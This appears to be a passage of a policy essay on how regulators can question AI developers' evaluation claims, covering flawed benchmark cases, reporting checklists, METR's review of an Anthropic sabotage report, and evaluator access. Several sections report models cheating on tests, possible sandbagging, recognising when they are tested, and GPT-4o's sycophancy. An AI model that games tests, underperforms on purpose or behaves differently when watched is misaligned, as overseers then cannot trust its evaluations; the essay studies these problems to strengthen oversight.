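| Llama 4 Maverick | Rated 1417 on LMArena | Too high | Meta released a different version | Is this the exact version you are releasing? | Partly in Meta's fine print; the released model's rank needed a new test |
| o3 | Solved 25.2% of FrontierMath | Too high for customers | Customers would get a different version and less computing | Which score will customers get? | OpenAI had published a lower score; the settings were in its files |
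| SWE-bench | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Errors both ways | Models had seen some repairs, and many tests were faulty | Who checked the tasks, and has the model seen the answers? | Only in new tests and inspections |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Time horizon of 11.3 hours | Unknown | How the model would have done without cheating | What is the score under each way of counting the cheating runs? | METR published three scores; a reliable one needs a new test |
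| Biology tests | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are below the thresholds | Possibly too reassuring | The result that would have changed the decision | What score would have changed your conclusion? | In the developers' files, if anywhere |
| Hacking tests | Models are unlikely to disrupt hacking | Score far too low | The model could not run the program it was attacking | Did the model have an attacker's tools? | In the published set-up; the size of the gap needed a new test |
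| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Good behavior and no sign of sandbagging | Possibly too reassuring | How the models act when they don't suspect a test | Could the model tell that it was being tested? | The system cards disclose the problem; no test has settled its size |
| GPT-4o and Workado | The update passed its tests; the detector is 98% accurate | Too high | OpenAI had no test for sycophancy; Workado's figure came from research abstracts | How does the test differ from real use? | For Workado, in the students' results; for GPT-4o, only in a new test |

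In six of the eight cases, already public information could have prompted the question. But public sources gave roughly the right number in only two of them: OpenAI's lower score for o3, and the students' results for the model inside Workado's detector. Finding the number in the other cases required a new test or the developer's files, and some still have no reliable number.

Six out of eight is probably an overestimate of how often careful reading would help. Outsiders found these errors because they could see that something was wrong. An error that leaves no public trace is much less likely to become a documented case.

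### Seven questions for one paragraph

The o3 case and the hacking tests can share a question, because both depend on the tools, attempts and computing a model gets. That leaves seven:

1. Did you test the exact version you are releasing, and how many other versions did you test?
2. What would the score be with the tools, attempts and computing that a customer or an attacker could have?
3. Who checked the tasks and the grading, and could the model have seen the answers?
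4. How did you look for cheating, and what is the score if you count those runs as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out?
5. What result would have changed your conclusion, and when did you decide that?
6. Could the model tell that it was being tested, and how do you know that it did its best?
7. How do the tasks and users in the test differ from real ones, and what have you measured in use?

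Suppose that the developer of the imaginary model Arden submits this paragraph to a regulator:

> Before launch, we evaluated Arden on 200 hacking tasks from a widely used benchmark. Using standard tools, Arden solved 30% of the tasks after we excluded invalid runs. This is well below the level that would concern us. We saw no evidence that Arden underperformed on purpose. The result matches our experience of Arden in everyday use, and we conclude that Arden needs no additional safeguards.

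The first sentence names the model but not the version. A good answer to question 1 would identify the checkpoint and its date, list any later changes, and give the results for every other checkpoint the developer tested. "We evaluated Arden throughout its development" would be evasive because it doesn't identify which version scored 30%.

"Widely used" means that the benchmark is popular, as SWE-bench Verified was. Because the developer is arguing that Arden is not dangerous, tests that reject correct solutions matter more here than leaked answers. The developer might answer question 3 by saying that two outside engineers checked all of Arden's failures and a random sample of its passes, and then stating how many tasks were faulty. Calling the benchmark an industry standard doesn't answer the question.

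The official should ask two questions about the second sentence. The first is how Arden scored at several computing budgets, because "standard tools" could mean almost anything. If Arden solved 30% of the tasks with 1 million tokens per task, 33% with 10 million and 34% with 50 million, then more computing would probably add little. The second is which attacker the developer had in mind. The official could not check an answer such as "We followed best practice in elicitation."

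The phrase "invalid runs" may hide the most important fact in the paragraph. Suppose the developer excluded 40 runs because Arden had cheated in them, and Arden solved 48 of the remaining 160, which gives the reported 30%. If the 40 runs count as failures, the score is 24%, and if they count as successes, it is 44%. In a good answer, the developer gives all three figures and explains who looked for cheating and how much of it they would have missed. It would be evasive to say that the problem affected only a few runs.

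"Comfortably below" implies that the developer has a cut-off, but the paragraph doesn't give one. The best answer to question 5 would give a number, such as 40%, the reason for choosing it, and a date showing that it was fixed before the first run. The official could then see that the excluded runs might change the conclusion, because 44% is over the limit. A developer may instead say that it made a holistic judgment. That can be reasonable when tests conflict, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4, but the developer should still be able to describe a set of results that would have changed its mind.

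A developer can truthfully write "we saw no evidence" without having looked. A good answer to question 6 describes a search that could have found evidence if there was any. For example, the developer might have planted examples of sandbagging and counted how many its grader caught, or trained Arden on correct answers and measured how much its score rose. "We can't rule it out" is also a good answer if it is true, and OpenAI said something close to it about GPT-6 Astra.

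The last sentence compares an attacker's tasks with ordinary users' work. To answer question 7, the developer should name the differences between them and report relevant evidence from actual use, such as how many hacking attempts its monitors caught and how often Arden had helped with them, rather than the number of satisfied customers.

All the evasive answers would fit almost any test result. An official can check whether the developer could have written the same sentence about a dangerous model. If so, the sentence is no evidence that this one is safe. A specific answer can still be false, as Workado's 98% figure was.

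### What reporting checklists would have caught

Researchers and governments have proposed several standard formats for reporting evaluations. Developers who used them would answer some of these questions before an official had to ask. STREAM is a checklist for chemical and biological tests, and other formats are more general.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations. Each report should also cover six topics: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators would also say when a result expires, for instance after substantial further training. OpenAI would have had to consider whether earlier results still applied before it updated GPT-4o, and Meta would have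 had to do the same before it cited the rating of a customized model.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each topic, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The scores averaged 0.86 across all topics. Only seven reports had any information on access and resources, and only three on how evaluators were chosen or paid. Yet access was crucial to Apollo's inconclusive test of Opus 4.6, which had to fit into a few days. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report with no outside review gets full marks for that topic if the lack of review is disclosed and justified.

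Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would go well beyond disclosure by requiring developers to list the assumptions behind a safety claim and defend them to outside experts. For existing models, the first three assumptions they list are that the developer has considered every important threat, that a model which fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that the testers have adequately elicited the model's abilities. The second applies to Claude Sonnet 4, because a developer that believes its proxy is valid has to explain why it may ignore a high score. Under the third, Meta would have had to defend a hacking test in which the model couldn't run the program.

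Barnett and Thiergart's list barely covers versions or cheating, though they don't present it as complete. The main difficulty is the penalty they propose, which is to stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions are very likely to hold. They also think developers currently can't justify several of the assumptions, particularly for models that might cause harm on their own. Applied strictly, their rule would halt development of the most advanced models. Supporters of a halt will see this as an advantage, but a regulator that doesn't want one could still require the list and the outside review.

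Checklists depend on somebody filling them in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this by collecting published results automatically. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and has a display mode for policy readers. It flags missing settings and cases in which two organizations report different scores for the same model and test. It would therefore have flagged o3 as soon as Epoch AI published a lower score for it.

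But 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so there was usually nothing to compare. Where more than one organization had reported a score, the results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need, such as the prompt format or the temperature. One missing setting is enough to count, so that figure may make the problem look worse than it is, but no automatic system can recover a setting that the developer never published.

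Official guidance is newer and narrower. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which contains CAISI, published a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. The guidance fits FrontierMath and SWE-bench well, but it was not designed for popular votes like LMArena's, trials with human participants, or the A/B tests that OpenAI relied on for GPT-4o.

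NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, issued its own best practices in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves the special difficulties of testing agents, such as designing scaffolds, to other guidance. But regulators have to interpret the results in a model report, and several of the eight cases involve agents.

The advice closest to an official's needs is *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, the Canadian department that houses the country's AI safety institute. It asks evaluators to disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. Workado would have failed on purpose and uses, Meta on the exact model and settings, and Epoch AI's early announcements about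 FrontierMath on conflict of interest. It also asks evaluators to say how far people have checked an AI grader's work, which is the main thing missing from Anthropic's search for sandbagging.

ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. These intervals would have helped readers of the biology trials but would not have exposed the central error in any of the eight cases, because none of those errors came from too small a sample.

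ISED's list doesn't cover how many versions a developer tested, how often the model cheated, or what result would have changed the decision. STREAM does cover the last of these. An official who used ISED's list as a template would still need to add questions 1, 4 and 5.

### How many claims outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) measured how many of developers' published claims outsiders could verify. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on six criteria for reproducibility. Outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims, or about 13, using the information released alongside them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the materials needed to repeat it.

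The study is a small proof of concept that uses its own scoring system. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. More importantly, a claim may be true even if nobody can verify it. Claims that anyone can verify may also mislead, such as the rating of 1417 that LMArena did give a Meta model.

A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, applied a looser standard and found better results. It analyzed 412 claims from 68 model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. The documents supported 38.1% of the claims well and left 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies are hard to compare because they judged different documents by different standards, but in both, most claims did not meet the standard applied.

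### What METR needed to see

METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much expert readers can learn when a developer answers their questions. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that the model's sabotage risk, the risk that its own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds several of the arguments for it weak.

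METR's staff read the unredacted report, including five passages that the public version leaves out. They also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and asked the company more than two dozen questions. The review took three weeks and two rounds.

The redacted passages made little difference to METR's conclusions, but Anthropic's answers led METR to drop three objections and reduce the severity of a fourth. In one answer, Anthropic said that its published test of covert, harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than the system card reported. Nobody could have learned this by reading the system card. The disclosure made the model slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

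Another of METR's objections required no special access. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job. The sabotage report states that none thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. But according to the public system card, three had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and that a survey like this would not reliably catch dangerous new abilities in any case. An official who compared the two documents could have found the discrepancy and asked how Anthropic had conducted the follow-up.

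METR's most serious disagreement was about evaluation awareness. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could hardly hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. METR argued that the model could probably recognize many of the artificial scenarios, and that Anthropic had not studied closely enough how this affected the model's behavior. METR also had evidence from its own time horizon tests, where it found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, though it had not used identical methods to look for them in the two models.

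Documents could not resolve this disagreement, so METR recommended new experiments. It also suggested that Anthropic keep some alignment tests that it never uses to improve its models, much as Epoch AI keeps a hold-out set of mathematics problems. METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a regulator deciding before a release would not have.

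METR's independence fell between an employee's and an inspector's. It takes no payment for such work, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but in the end METR only rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to let developers only redact text.

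### Levels of access and their costs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. They believe these levels correspond to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't explain what each standard means in practice. The last column applies the levels to the cases above.

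| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers from the model, with minimal information about it | Minor updates and low-risk models | The released Maverick's true rank; GPT-4o's sycophancy |
| 2 | Limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, such as internal test results | Large improvements in ability | Meta's other variants; the settings behind o3's score |
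| 3 | Full access to the internals, including further training, with comprehensive information | Leaps in ability, or releases that depend on the test results | Abilities that a model hides by sandbagging |

Outside evaluators need time as well as access. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations let evaluators design new tests and repeat those that go wrong.

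Developers have good reasons to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can work out details of its design, such as its size. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A dishonest evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a real attack, and information about a developer's safety filters would help anyone trying to get around them. Supervising outsiders also takes staff away from other work, and a month of testing can delay a launch.

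Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and rooms where auditors read documents on site. Charnock and colleagues conclude that these methods can probably deal with most of the problem. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often choose outside assessments that no law requires. That argument is weaker, because a developer that volunteers can set the terms. Anthropic gave Apollo a few days with Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show that the company would have benefited on balance from giving it a month.

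Cryptography might eventually settle question 1 without requiring anyone to trust the developer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a system in which an auditor's computers issue a certificate for the exact model they tested and store the certificate in a public registry. Customers could then check that they were using the same model. In 2024 this was still a research problem, and Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

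### Who would do the testing

Regulators can use deeper access only if they have people who know how. The European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that its AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counts a total of 71 people in the AI Office's two enforcement units and reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 positions in 2027. The Commission can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

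That would bring the two units to roughly 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. He also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Money alone may not be enough to hire more testers, because regulators have to compete for them with the developers they supervise.

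The US center, CAISI, has a small budget for its task. Congress allocated it $10 million last year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House ask for full funding of the center's parent agency. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and considers this far too little. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

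Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* describes agreements that let CAISI test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, in addition to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. How the government uses the results is less clear. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. At the end of June, a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, state and foreign regulators can't count on seeing its results.

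Britain started with more money. In 2023 its government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. AISI has since produced much of the best public evidence on cheating, sandbagging and computing budgets, but it still depends on developers' cooperation.

Running the tests can be cheap, as it was for AISI's hacking tasks. The main expense is the people who design the tasks, read the transcripts and notice when a test has gone wrong.

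### Literacy or independent testing first

Some people think governments should first teach officials to read evaluations. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests three questions: what exactly is the developer claiming, what did it test, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim? Workado's advertising would have failed all three. Officials already receive model reports and can't wait for a laboratory, and they can ask these questions without new equipment.

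An official who doesn't understand cheating or elicitation can misread an independent evaluator's report as easily as a developer's. METR gave three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's result on its hardest network depends on several conditions, some of which raise the result while others lower it.

The opposing view is that literacy lets officials see when a claim is unsupported, but not whether it is false. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, consider independence and resources the central problems. They describe a law school, with its own AI governance experts, that nearly signed a software license forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The clause was removed after last-minute negotiations. The school had plenty of literacy, but it would have had to rely on the vendor's claims if it had no right to test the product.

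Even a well-read official may lack the expertise to follow up on a developer's answer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that investigating misleading disclosures about training data is probably beyond the agencies that now handle privacy and consumer protection. Disclosures about evaluations are unlikely to be easier to investigate. Developers can also learn what a good answer sounds like, and ISED warns that rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. Secret tests are harder to prepare for. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new US program that tests models on data their developers have not seen, though it starts with models that interpret images.

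Legislators can require both transparency from developers and audits by independent organizations. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office that would also override state AI laws, has a section on each.

Literacy should probably come first, because an agency can teach its staff seven questions much sooner than it can hire a team of testers, and those staff will have to decide which tests to commission. Most of the money should still go to testing. Reading exposed the problem with Workado at almost no cost, but the most dangerous errors concern biology, hacking and models that recognize tests. A well-informed official could have established that the evidence in those cases was inadequate, but someone would still have had to test the models to find out what they could do.

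The case for literacy also assumes that trained officials catch more errors in model reports than untrained ones, but no published study appears to have tested this. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including policy staff, about their Evaluation Cards, and Staufer and colleagues interviewed 10 experts about theirs. Interviews can show which information people want, but not whether they would notice errors in it.

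A fairly simple experiment could test whether training helps officials catch these errors. Researchers could train a randomly chosen half of a group of officials, then give everyone a set of model reports, some sound and some with a planted error such as an untested checkpoint or an unexplained exclusion. They would need to count false alarms as well as catches, since training might only make people suspicious of everything. If untrained officials caught 30% of the errors and trained ones 50%, and each official read one faulty report, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times the staff of the EU's AI safety unit, but each official could read several reports, and regulators in different countries could take part together.
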